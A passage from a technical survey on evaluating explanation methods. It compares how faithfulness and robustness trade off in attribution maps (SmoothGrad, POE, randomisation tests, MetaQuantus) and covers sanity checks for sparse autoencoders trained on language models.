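λ_F · Σₙ ‖Eₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖² + λ_R · Σₙ,ₘ s(xₙ, xₘ)·‖Eₙ − Eₘ‖².

The first sum is gradient matching. The second penalises differences between explanations, with weights s that can be larger for similar inputs. The user chooses λ_F and λ_R, and can add terms for other properties, such as using few features.

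In the ripple example, the gradient's scores for x₁ at the two inputs are 13 and −7. With s = 1, weighting faithfulness and robustness equally gives scores of 5 and 1. Putting 90% of the weight on faithfulness gives 9.9 and −3.9, while putting 99% on robustness gives 3.03 and 2.97.

POE solves for all the explanations together. If the inputs aren't known in advance, it treats gradients at sample points as noisy observations of an unknown explanation function. It then estimates that function by Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves. In a test with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, these estimates quickly approached the exact solutions as the number of sample points grew.

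Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with SmoothGrad, LIME and two methods that search for or mix explanations, mostly on simple functions of three variables. Increasing SmoothGrad's noise often failed to trade faithfulness for robustness. Two of their functions show why:

- *Cubic.* The gradient of x³ is 3x², and smoothing turns it into 3x² + 3σ². This adds the same amount to every score at every input, so the distances between explanations stay the same while faithfulness gets worse.
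- *Exponential.* Smoothing multiplies the gradient of eˣ by e^(σ²/2). With σ = 1, every score is 65% larger, so the distances between explanations grow and faithfulness gets worse too.

The exponential doesn't contradict the first smoothing theorem, which compares the smoothed explanation at x with the original explanations of x's neighbours, because the neighbours' average max-sensitivity grows by the same factor. The results also depend on scale. If the evaluator rescales explanations to length 1, as in the max-sensitivity experiments, smoothing doesn't change the exponential's explanations and makes the cubic's more alike.

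These experiments are somewhat unfair to SmoothGrad because they set s = 1 for every pair of inputs. An explanation at x = −5 then has to resemble one at x = 5 as closely as it resembles its immediate neighbours, which a local smoother can't be expected to achieve. POE does well partly because it minimises the same quantities used as scores, but its results still show that better combinations of robustness and faithfulness are possible than those SmoothGrad and LIME produce.

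The choice of weights can affect what users learn. On the cubic function, POE's explanations at trade-off settings of 0.1 and 0.9 scored only 0.78 (1 is full agreement) for agreement on the most important feature. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies by Nofshin and colleagues in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but answered "what if" questions better with robust ones. This fits the ripple example, where the gradient describes the function at the point and the smoothed gradient predicts the effect of larger changes.

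### Retraining the model

The other way to stabilise explanations is to train a smoother model. *Smoothed geometry for robust attribution* proposes both a training penalty that encourages steadier gradients and a smoothing technique that does not change the model.

Yeh and colleagues show why retraining can avoid the trade-off. If the model's curvature near x is at most L, the gradient's max-sensitivity is at most L·r, and its infidelity is at most a multiple of L². Lowering L reduces both limits. Retraining to remove the ripple, for example, would leave the model 3x₁ + x₂, whose gradient is the same everywhere and gives the exact effect of a change of any size.

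Penalising curvature directly is expensive, so they use *adversarial training*, which alters each training input within a limit ε to raise the model's error and trains on the result. For two classes, they prove that the adversarial loss is at most the ordinary loss plus ε times the average gradient size plus ε²/2 times the average worst curvature nearby. They infer that adversarial training reduces gradients and curvature. The inference is weak, because pushing down a quantity doesn't necessarily push down an upper limit on it. The experiment on MNIST is better evidence:

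| Method | Max-sensitivity, ordinary → adversarially trained model | Infidelity, ordinary → adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.32 → 0.21 | 2.42 → 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.05 → 0.16 | 1.78 → 0.21 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.35 → 0.23 | 1.20 → 0.14 |
| Square | 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.46 → 0.06 |

The drop from 2.32 to 0.21 probably overstates the gain in robustness. Two explanations of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so the gradient's figures seem to lack the usual rescaling to length 1. KernelSHAP and Square improved less.

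The fall in infidelity also needs careful interpretation, because Square already had the lowest infidelity possible for any attribution, and its figure still fell by almost 90%. Either the adversarially trained model was easier for any attribution to approximate, or its outputs varied less, which lowers infidelity because it is measured in squared units of the output. The gradient did not improve relative to Square, since its infidelity was 5.3 times Square's for the ordinary model and 6 times Square's for the adversarially trained one.

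Other training methods target explanations more directly. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) train models so that the top-ranked features stay the same under small changes. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) introduces ATEX, which needs only the model's predictions and gradients and makes even plain gradient maps smoother.

But retraining changes the model being explained. A lender can retrain a model before using it, and applicants would then get stable reasons for decisions that the new model actually made. If the old model has already rejected someone, an explanation of its smoother replacement doesn't give the reasons for that rejection. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* attributes fragile explanations mainly to the models, but notes that adversarial training isn't always possible. It proposes keeping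 the model and deliberately explaining the local neighbourhood instead.

### Does smoothing weaken the response to the model?

Smoothing could make explanations less sensitive to changes in the model as well as less faithful. With SmoothGrad, the difference between two models' smoothed gradients is the smoothed difference between their gradients, so smoothing keeps broad differences and removes fine ones. The gradients of 3x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ + 2x₂ are 4.12 apart with or without smoothing. But if the second model is instead 3x₁ + x₂ with the ripple added, the gradients at x₁ = 0 are 10 apart before smoothing and 0.11 apart afterwards.

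Direct evidence from large networks is limited. Yeh and colleagues randomised the final layer of a ResNet-50 and computed the rank correlation between explanations of the original and randomised networks, where a lower correlation means the explanation responded more strongly to the randomisation.

| Explanation | Correlation with signs | Correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
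| Gradient, smoothed | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Square | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Smoothing slightly strengthened the response when signs were kept but slightly weakened it when absolute values were used. The sMPRT results also point to a weaker response, although part of that apparent loss may only be the removal of noise.

Neither experiment shows how much smoothing is safe. The ResNet-50 test randomised one layer and used one level of smoothing, and sMPRT was designed to correct the randomisation test, not to measure how much smoothing reduces faithfulness. A direct test would increase the smoothing step by step on both a trained and a fully randomised network, and track max-sensitivity and infidelity. No such test seems to have been published.

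## Studies that score methods on both criteria

Few researchers have tested the same explanation methods on both criteria. Yin and colleagues score every method on "sensitivity" and "stability", but they measure sensitivity by the minimal-perturbation criterion, which is the smallest change to the top-ranked words that flips the prediction. They never change the model, so they don't test sensitivity as defined here. Their results do show how much a method's ranking depends on the criterion.

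### Text classifiers

Yin and colleagues explained the predictions of BERT and a BiLSTM, a smaller recurrent network. The models sorted film reviews (SST-2) and customer reviews (Yelp) into positive and negative, and news articles (AGNews) into world and business. For each data set, the researchers explained predictions on 200 test examples and averaged the results over three separately trained copies of each model.

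The researchers applied the minimal-perturbation criterion to the top 10% of the words in each explanation, then to larger shares up to 50%, and combined the results into one score. To test stability, they started with the highest-ranked word, tried its synonyms and kept the one that changed the ranking most, then moved on to the next word. They replaced at most four words and limited the change in the predicted probability to 0.1 for BERT and 0.2 for the BiLSTM.

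They also introduced new explanation methods. *VaPGD* starts from the word embeddings and takes 50 small steps that lower the predicted class's score, staying within a set distance of the start. A word's importance is how far its embedding has moved. With a single step, VaPGD reduces to the size of the gradient at each word. *PGDInp* multiplies the movement by the embedding, just as gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding.

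The table gives the results for BERT. Higher is better for comprehensiveness and stability, and lower is better for the minimal perturbation.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 | Minimal perturbation, SST-2 | Stability, SST-2 | Stability, AGNews | Stability, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.458 | 0.115 | 0.002 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.604 | 0.609 | 0.662 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 | 0.761 | 0.793 |
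| PGDInp | 0.390 | 0.560 | 0.605 | 0.590 | 0.628 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.853 | 0.869 | 0.832 |
| Gradient size | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.798 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.820 | 0.351 | 0.457 | 0.569 |
| Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.814 | 0.336 | 0.390 | 0.559 |
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 | −0.392 | −0.254 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness on all three data sets, but its explanations of Yelp reviews before and after the synonym swaps were essentially unrelated. VaPGD came first or tied for first on both new criteria in every setting, though its lead over gradient size on BERT was tiny. The minimal-perturbation criterion also favours VaPGD somewhat, because VaPGD ranks words with the same kind of search the criterion uses.

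LIME's poor stability may be mostly sampling error. Its stability falls as texts get longer, from SST-2 sentences (19 words on average) to AGNews articles (36) to Yelp reviews (120). This happens with the BiLSTM too, where stability drops from 0.563 to 0.292 to 0.137. Gradient size and Integrated Gradients show no comparable drop. LIME used at most 800 altered copies of each text, from which it had to estimate about 120 scores for a typical Yelp review. The synonym search adds to the problem because it keeps the most different ranking it finds. The study reports no reruns of LIME on the unchanged reviews, so it is unknown how much the rankings vary by chance.

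Across the eight real methods in the table, the minimal-perturbation and stability results on SST-2 have a rank correlation of 0.81. Comprehensiveness has a correlation of only 0.26 with the minimal-perturbation results and 0.21 with the stability results. The gap is wider for the BiLSTM, where VaPGD's comprehensiveness on SST-2 was 0.229, close to the 0.162 of random scores and far below LIME's 0.609.

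The gap arises partly because the criteria differ in how they score words that count against the prediction. Yin and colleagues give the example of a review that the model classifies as positive although it contains the word "hate". Deleting "hate" doesn't lower the positive score, so highlighting it doesn't improve an explanation's comprehensiveness. But changing the word's embedding to something more negative could flip the prediction, so highlighting it does improve the result under the minimal-perturbation criterion. Comprehensiveness is therefore the better criterion for users who want to know what supported the prediction, and minimal perturbation is better for those who want to know what could overturn it.

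Changing embeddings also disturbs the input less than deleting words. Yin and colleagues tested this on a dependency parser, a model that identifies which words in a sentence depend on which others. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", the parser must attach "with" to either "saw" or "cat". On 100 sentences with this kind of ambiguity, deleting words left the parser's output about 80% similar to the original, while changing embeddings left it about 95% similar. LIME and occlusion again did best on comprehensiveness, and VaPGD did best on the minimal perturbation.

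One weakness of the stability test is that its synonyms came from an automatic search for words with similar embeddings, which can differ in meaning. In one AGNews article, the search changed "general motors" to "comprehensive motors" and "billion" to "trillion". The model's output didn't change, but DeepLIFT's rankings before and after had a correlation of only 0.317. If the model relied on the company's name in the original article, it must have relied on other words in the altered one, so a faithful explanation would change too. Two of the printed BERT examples also exceed the limit on output change, with changes of 0.12 and 0.15. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a low stability score can result from the model as well as the explanation method.

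An explainer could do well on both criteria without using the model at all. For example, it could look up each word of a film review in a fixed dictionary of emotional words and rank "superb" and "awful" above "film" and "the". Any competent sentiment classifier depends on such emotional words, so changing them would easily flip its predictions. If the dictionary gave synonyms similar scores, the ranking would also survive synonym swaps. Only a test that changes the model would expose this explainer, because its ranking would stay the same after the evaluator randomised every weight in BERT.

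### Randomised weights and noisy inputs

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. They measured how well the maps located the abnormality and checked whether the maps changed when they randomised the network's weights. They also tested repeatability, which is agreement between maps from separately trained networks of the same architecture, and reproducibility, which is agreement across architectures. Every method failed at least one of these tests.

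Repeatability and reproducibility test robustness only if the networks being compared work in the same way. Models in a Rashomon set, which perform about equally well, may work differently, so a failure on weight randomisation is easier to interpret than a failure on repeatability.

A cleaner pairing of the two tests keeps the network fixed for the robustness test and adds noise to the input. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) did this in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* for nine attribution methods and four ImageNet classifiers: three convolutional networks (ResNet50, ConvNeXt and VGG16) and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On 100 images, they measured average sensitivity under noise and the rank correlation between maps from the original and randomised networks.

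Some of the methods are new here:

- *RISE* covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high.
- *Smooth Pixel Mask* searches for a region of fixed size that matters most to the output.
- *Information Bottleneck Attribution* (IBA) adds noise to limit how much information gets through, and keeps the regions that the prediction needs.
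- *Grad-SHAP* estimates Shapley values from gradients.
- *NEMt* and *Ra-NEM* train a second network to produce the map directly. Ra-NEM is Møller and colleagues' own method.

The study averages each method's correlations over the four networks, which can hide large values. Grad-CAM++ had a correlation of 0.240 on ResNet50 and −0.485 on VGG16, but its average was only −0.082. A strong negative correlation means that the randomised network's map tends to be high where the original was low, so the two maps are still related. A method that depends on the trained weights should have a correlation near zero on every network.

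The table below gives each method's range of scores across the networks. A method passes the randomisation test if its correlation is between −0.1 and 0.1 on every network, and the robustness test if its average sensitivity is below 0.5 on every network. Møller and colleagues set no cut-offs, and the ones used here are arbitrary.

| Method | Correlation after randomisation | Average sensitivity | Randomisation | Robustness |
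|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | −0.03 to 0.00 | 0.26 to 0.44 | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.98 to 1.76 | Pass | Fail |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.01 to 0.02 | 1.02 to 2.07 | Pass | Fail |
| Ra-NEM | −0.10 to 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.20 | Fail | Pass |
| IBA (no ViT results) | −0.30 to −0.07 | 0.08 to 0.31 | Fail | Pass |
| Gradient | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.85 to 2.67 | Fail | Fail |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | 0.03 to 0.28 | 0.67 to 0.78 | Fail | Fail |
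| NEMt (no correlation for VGG16) | 0.04 to 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.60 | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ (no correlation for ViT) | −0.49 to 0.24 | 0.11 to 1.63 | Fail | Fail |

All four combinations of pass and fail occur, so in practice, as in theory, neither result predicts the other. Raising the first cut-off to 0.2 would let Ra-NEM and the gradient pass the randomisation test, and RISE and Ra-NEM would then pass both tests. Møller and colleagues say that only Ra-NEM passed this test, because its average correlation was 0.051.

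There is another reason to be cautious about Ra-NEM's result. Its second network takes the explained model's internal activations as input. If Møller and colleagues randomised the explained model without retraining the second network, that network received activations unlike those it was trained on. Its map would then change whether or not the original map was faithful. They make a similar point when they call the result unsurprising, because Ra-NEM receives only these activations and not the image. A harder test would train a new second network for the randomised model and compare the two maps.

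RISE uses random masks, so noise could also partly explain its near-zero correlations. Its low average sensitivity makes this less of a concern, because maps for the trained networks that were mostly noise would have differed a lot between the original and noisy images, unless the software reused the same masks. RISE's main drawback is that it is slow, taking about 3,000 times as long as Ra-NEM.

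The robustness figures are not fully comparable across methods because the distances partly depend on the scale of each method's scores. The gradient's average sensitivity on ConvNeXt was 2.67, but two explanations of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. The near-zero correlations for Integrated Gradients match the 2018 results with signs kept. In those experiments, the absolute values remained similar after randomisation.

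Møller and colleagues also measured faithfulness by adding features to a blurred image in order of importance, deleting them from the original in the same order, and comparing how the class score changed. Ra-NEM had the best average, 0.494, ahead of IBA at 0.455 and RISE at 0.422. Its training objective is this same kind of score, which gives it an advantage here. On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth with 0.395, while RISE scored 0.532.

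### Does the explanation change when the prediction does?

The randomisation test replaces a model's weights with random values and checks only whether the explanation changes. *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) proposes a finer comparison called SenC, which tests for both change and stability. Changing the features and parameters that most affect the prediction should also change the explanation most, while changing those that hardly affect the prediction should hardly change the explanation.

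The version for input features works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of about 50 pixels each.
2. Remove a random subset of patches, then run the model and the explanation method on what is left.
3. Give the patches that remain a prediction score of 1 − |ΔP|, where ΔP is the change in the model's confidence. Give them an explanation score equal to the rank correlation between the new explanation and the original.
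4. Repeat this with 5,000 random subsets and add up both scores for each patch. A patch gets a high total if the prediction, or the explanation, tends to survive when the patch is present.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the two sets of totals. The result is SenC, and 1 is the best possible value.

The parameter version removes groups of weights instead of patches. In a convolutional layer, a group is all the weights that produce one output channel. Tan used 10,000 random subsets per layer and averaged the results over the layers. This took so long that he tested only 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the feature version, and left out LIME and similar methods.

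On MNIST, every method except Grad-CAM had an average feature SenC above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, the scores dropped sharply. LRP fell from 0.609 to −0.012, no better than random explanations, and DeepLIFT scored highest, at 0.351. Parameter scores were lower throughout. On MNIST they ranged from 0.14 for Grad-CAM to 0.32 for Integrated Gradients, and on CIFAR-10 only DeepLIFT clearly stayed above 0.1. On a third data set, photographs of German traffic signs, the gradient, LRP and Grad-CAM scored no higher than random explanations on parameter consistency. Early convolutional layers had much higher scores than fully connected ones, which Tan attributes partly to the difficulty of removing weights from a densely connected layer without damaging the rest.

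We can learn little about the model from the high scores on MNIST. An input-only explainer would probably score well too, because removing part of the digit changes both the prediction and the explainer's copy of the image. The parameter version doesn't have this problem, since an input-only explanation stays the same whichever weights the evaluator removes.

The feature version can also penalise a correct explanation for being stable. For the model 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 2), removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 and removing x₂ lowers it by 2. The gradient is (3, 1) in every case, so its correlation with the original gradient is always 1. The two features' explanation totals then differ only because the random subsets included one feature more often than the other. SenC's score for the gradient is therefore meaningless here, although the gradient describes this model perfectly and is completely robust.

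SenC is also limited because its final rank correlation ignores the size of the changes. An explanation that changes only slightly can still score well if it changes most when the important channels are missing. Guided Backpropagation, for example, barely responds to randomisation in ReLU networks, yet it had one of the two highest parameter scores on MNIST, 0.29. SenC therefore complements the randomisation test but can't replace it.

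Tan also asked 21 people to rate explanations of a vision transformer's predictions on ten ImageNet classes, from 0 (hardly any information) to 10 (the basis of the prediction is fully clear). Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM had relatively high ratings and high SenC, while the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT were low on both. This is weak evidence of a link, because it covers only five methods and no correlation coefficient was reported. The ratings are also evidence about plausibility, because participants had no way of knowing what the model relied on. The ranking of methods changed with the model, which may be the more useful result. DeepLIFT was the best method on CIFAR-10 and one of the worst on the transformer, while Grad-CAM did poorly on CIFAR-10 and well on the transformer.

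### The same two demands on the metrics

If explanations should resist noise and respond to real changes, the metrics that evaluate them should too. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a test of metrics based on this idea. Hedström later used MetaQuantus to evaluate the repaired versions of the parameter randomisation test.

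The evaluator changes either the input or the model's weights, slightly in one run and severely in another. A change is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it doesn't. For the weights, typical choices are to multiply each one by a random number with mean 1 and a spread of 0.001 for a minor change or 2 for a disruptive one. MetaQuantus then computes four scores between 0 and 1:

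- *Unchanged scores.* After a minor change, the metric's results should have the same distribution as before. The score is the average p-value of a statistical test for a difference, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.
- *Changed scores.* After a disruptive change, the distribution should differ. The score is 1 minus the average p-value.
- *Unchanged ranking.* After a minor change, the metric should rank the explanation methods in the same order. The score is the share of ranks that stay the same.
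- *Worse scores.* After a disruptive change, the metric should give the explanations a worse result than before. The score is the share of cases in which it does.

The overall score is the average of the four. Hedström and colleagues applied their framework to ten metrics on four image data sets, and the table gives the ImageNet results for six of the metrics. The four scores come from changes to the weights, while the last column also includes changes to the input. The bottom row shows an artificial metric that always returns the same results, which Hedström and colleagues used to check the framework.

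| Metric | Unchanged scores | Changed scores | Unchanged ranking | Worse scores | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion test (pixel flipping) | 0.515 | 1.000 | 0.719 | 0.863 | 0.698 |
| Parameter randomisation test | 0.465 | 0.563 | 0.954 | 0.541 | 0.697 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.498 | 0.485 | 0.895 | 0.498 | 0.615 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.023 | 0.610 |
| Pointing game | 0.868 | 0.102 | 0.935 | 0.026 | 0.537 |
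| Faithfulness correlation | 0.497 | 0.586 | 0.329 | 0.546 | 0.480 |
| Constant metric | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

No metric scored close to 1. Randomisation and robustness metrics did best on average across the four data sets. Hedström and colleagues suggest this may be because such metrics already involve random changes.

The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside an outline of the object. Severe changes to the model's weights hardly affected its results. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to the size of the outlines, since a large outline can contain the highest-scoring pixel of even a poor map.

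Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation did badly on ranking. The ImageNet test included three explanation methods, so a metric that ranked them at random would keep a third of the ranks, and faithfulness correlation kept 33%. Using it to choose among these methods for a single image was no better than choosing at random.

Max-sensitivity scored 0.023, meaning that when Hedström and colleagues severely changed the weights, explanations measured as less stable in only about 2% of cases. Explanations of a broken network can be perfectly stable, so a robustness measure can correctly give them a good result. The requirement that every metric give worse results for a disrupted model therefore doesn't suit max-sensitivity, and Hedström and colleagues don't expect metrics to reach 1 on this score. But an evaluator who measured only max-sensitivity could replace a working model with a broken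 one and see an apparent improvement.

The overall score also has problems. When a minor change makes no difference to a metric apart from random variation, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average about 0.5. A metric with any randomness should therefore get only about 0.5 for unchanged scores, and most of the metrics in the table are near that value. The constant metric gets 1 because its results are always identical, which helps raise its overall score to 0.5, above that of faithfulness correlation. The constant metric's failure is obvious from the detailed scores, as Hedström and colleagues intended, but not from the average.

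They also caution that a reliable metric may not measure what it is meant to. A metric that consistently gave high scores to edge-like maps could resist minor noise and react to severe noise, but still measure faithfulness poorly.

Their printed formula for max-sensitivity divides the change in the explanation by the length of the input image, which Yeh and colleagues' formula does not do. This kind of rescaling could explain why pure noise got a near-perfect score in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' test.

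### Redundant and conflicting metrics

An evaluator who wants to cover both criteria also needs to know which metrics overlap. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 metrics on nine explanation methods and three dummy methods. They ran ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and another ResNet-50 on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images.

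They measured agreement between metrics with Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is the share of pairs of methods that two metrics rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They called two metrics potentially redundant if τ was above 0.9, which means that the metrics rank more than 95% of the pairs in the same order.

Two pairs of metrics, each pair from a single family, reached this threshold on ImageNet. One pair measures complexity, meaning whether a map concentrates its scores on a few pixels. The other pair, max-sensitivity and average sensitivity, had a τ of 0.91 for ResNet-50 and 1.0 for VGG-16. On CIFAR-10 its τ was 0.88, just below the threshold.

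The two robustness measures were redundant, possibly because Stassin and colleagues estimated them from only ten random points per image. The measures might rank the methods differently after a deliberate search for the worst point. For ordinary random noise, though, reporting both adds little.

The three dummies were a map of random numbers (a pure-noise explainer), an edge detector (input-only) and a bright spot in the centre of the image (constant). A study that used only one of the two criteria could rank a dummy first, but using both criteria rules out all three.

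Stassin and colleagues also found that the value used to replace deleted pixels, such as black, white or random, significantly affected the results of faithfulness metrics. Shanklin and colleagues proved that accepted faithfulness measures can give opposite results. Given both findings, adding more faithfulness metrics won't necessarily settle which method is best.

Computing time may be one reason so few studies cover both criteria. Stassin and colleagues needed about 22 hours to compute average sensitivity for a single explanation method, even with only ten random points per image and five jobs running in parallel on a graphics card. Møller and colleagues cut their sample from 1,000 images to 100 for the robustness and randomisation tests because of the computation involved.

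Sarpong and Commey's 2026 reporting checklist for attribution studies lists a randomisation check and a stability metric as separate items. Keeping them separate matters because a method that fails one test can have the same average as a method that is mediocre on both. In Møller and colleagues' comparison, for example, Integrated Gradients and IBA could have similar averages, but someone debugging a model needs the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients, while someone explaining a noisy X-ray needs the robustness of IBA.

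## The two criteria applied to the internals of language models

Attribution methods score the parts of an input, but many language model researchers want to know what the numbers inside the model represent. Sensitivity and robustness apply to their methods too.

### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. A single number may respond to several unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. A common hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. The model can store more directions than the vectors have dimensions, as long as only a few are in use at a time.

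A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to find such directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, plus a constant:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

A feature is an entry of z together with its direction. If h is (3, 4) and one of the directions is (0.6, 0.8), a single feature with the value 5 reproduces h exactly. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping few features active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Each vector had 2,304 numbers, and each autoencoder had 73,728 features, with about 160 active per token in the main comparisons.

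Nobody can label that many features by hand, so researchers use a language model. The model is given the passages where a feature is most active and writes a short description of the feature. To check the description, a language model uses it to predict where the feature is active in other passages. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

### Untrained language models

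Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, brought the idea of the 2018 parameter randomisation test to sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate autoencoders on the normal models and on three randomised versions:

- the model's actual weights before any training;
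- new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but keeping the trained token embeddings.

As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token appeared, so the same token entered the model as a different vector each time.

Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens and had 32 active features per token. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each. They gave a language model each feature's description and passages with certain tokens marked, and it judged whether the marked tokens fit the description. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control's were near chance. The randomised models' reconstruction measures were also broadly closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Training the autoencoders on a billion tokens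 gave similar results for the two models they tried.

The smallest models were an exception, because their randomised versions had relatively low interpretability scores. The gap between randomised and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments, on one-layer language models and on models of chess games, in which training made a clear difference. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, is not necessarily rare.

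These results don't show that sparse autoencoders are insensitive to training. The 2018 test compares two explanations, whereas Heap and colleagues compare two scores. Two autoencoders can get the same score with accurate descriptions of completely different features.

The features did differ. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one feature was active on the word "papers" and was labeled correctly. Even a random network turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. The control scores poorly because it removes this consistency.

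Heap and colleagues measured the specificity of features by the entropy of their activity across tokens, which is low for a feature that responds to only a few tokens. In trained models, this entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Randomised models' features tended to have worse labels when they responded to a wider range of tokens. Only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels.

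The interpretability score did not reflect this difference, and it does not reflect some other faults either. On Pythia-1B, autoencoders with far too few features were clearly worse at reconstruction, but their interpretability scores stayed about the same.

Random networks may also have structure worth describing. Suppose the input vectors are x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and the columns of D are directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder can still find a sparse description. In experiments with artificial data, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or creating sparsity matters more in language models. They say that an autoencoder may be faithfully describing the simple computation a random network performs. They also say that their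 results concern the average scores, not whether autoencoders capture anything that training adds.

### Random autoencoders

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model being explained. Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained language model and randomised the explainer, by fixing part of the autoencoder at random values. If the usual scores show that an autoencoder has discovered the model's features, an autoencoder that can't learn its own directions should score much worse.

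They tried three restrictions. A *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change, so only the encoder learns. A *frozen encoder* uses fixed random patterns to determine what activates each feature, and learns only the activation threshold. A *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

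The table shows one architecture, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing is the accuracy with which the single best feature predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing gives 0.5. Editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak.

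| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version also averaged 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained autoencoders, but no single baseline matches them on every measure. Their headline figure for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the one for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. With only three training runs per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions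 are equal.

The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's gain over that baseline was only a quarter of the trained autoencoder's. On layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so the test could hardly have distinguished them.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the permitted directions have almost no chance of including any particular true feature, but a cosine of 0.6 may be enough for many purposes. When they raised the minimum cosine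 to the starting point to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to at most 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691 and editing to 0.681, while probing fell only to 0.637.

The probing result is the most convincing. The frozen decoder, which had no learned directions, kept 87% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. Among 73,728 features, some will correlate with sentiment by chance, and the test uses the best one.

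Experiments with artificial data don't need such baselines because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, some used far more often than others. All four kinds of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequently used. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

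One could object that groups of features may be meaningful even if individual features aren't. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and edit individual features, and that trained autoencoders had only a modest lead when probing used the best five features. They describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### The random network as a null hypothesis

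*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons a routine statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

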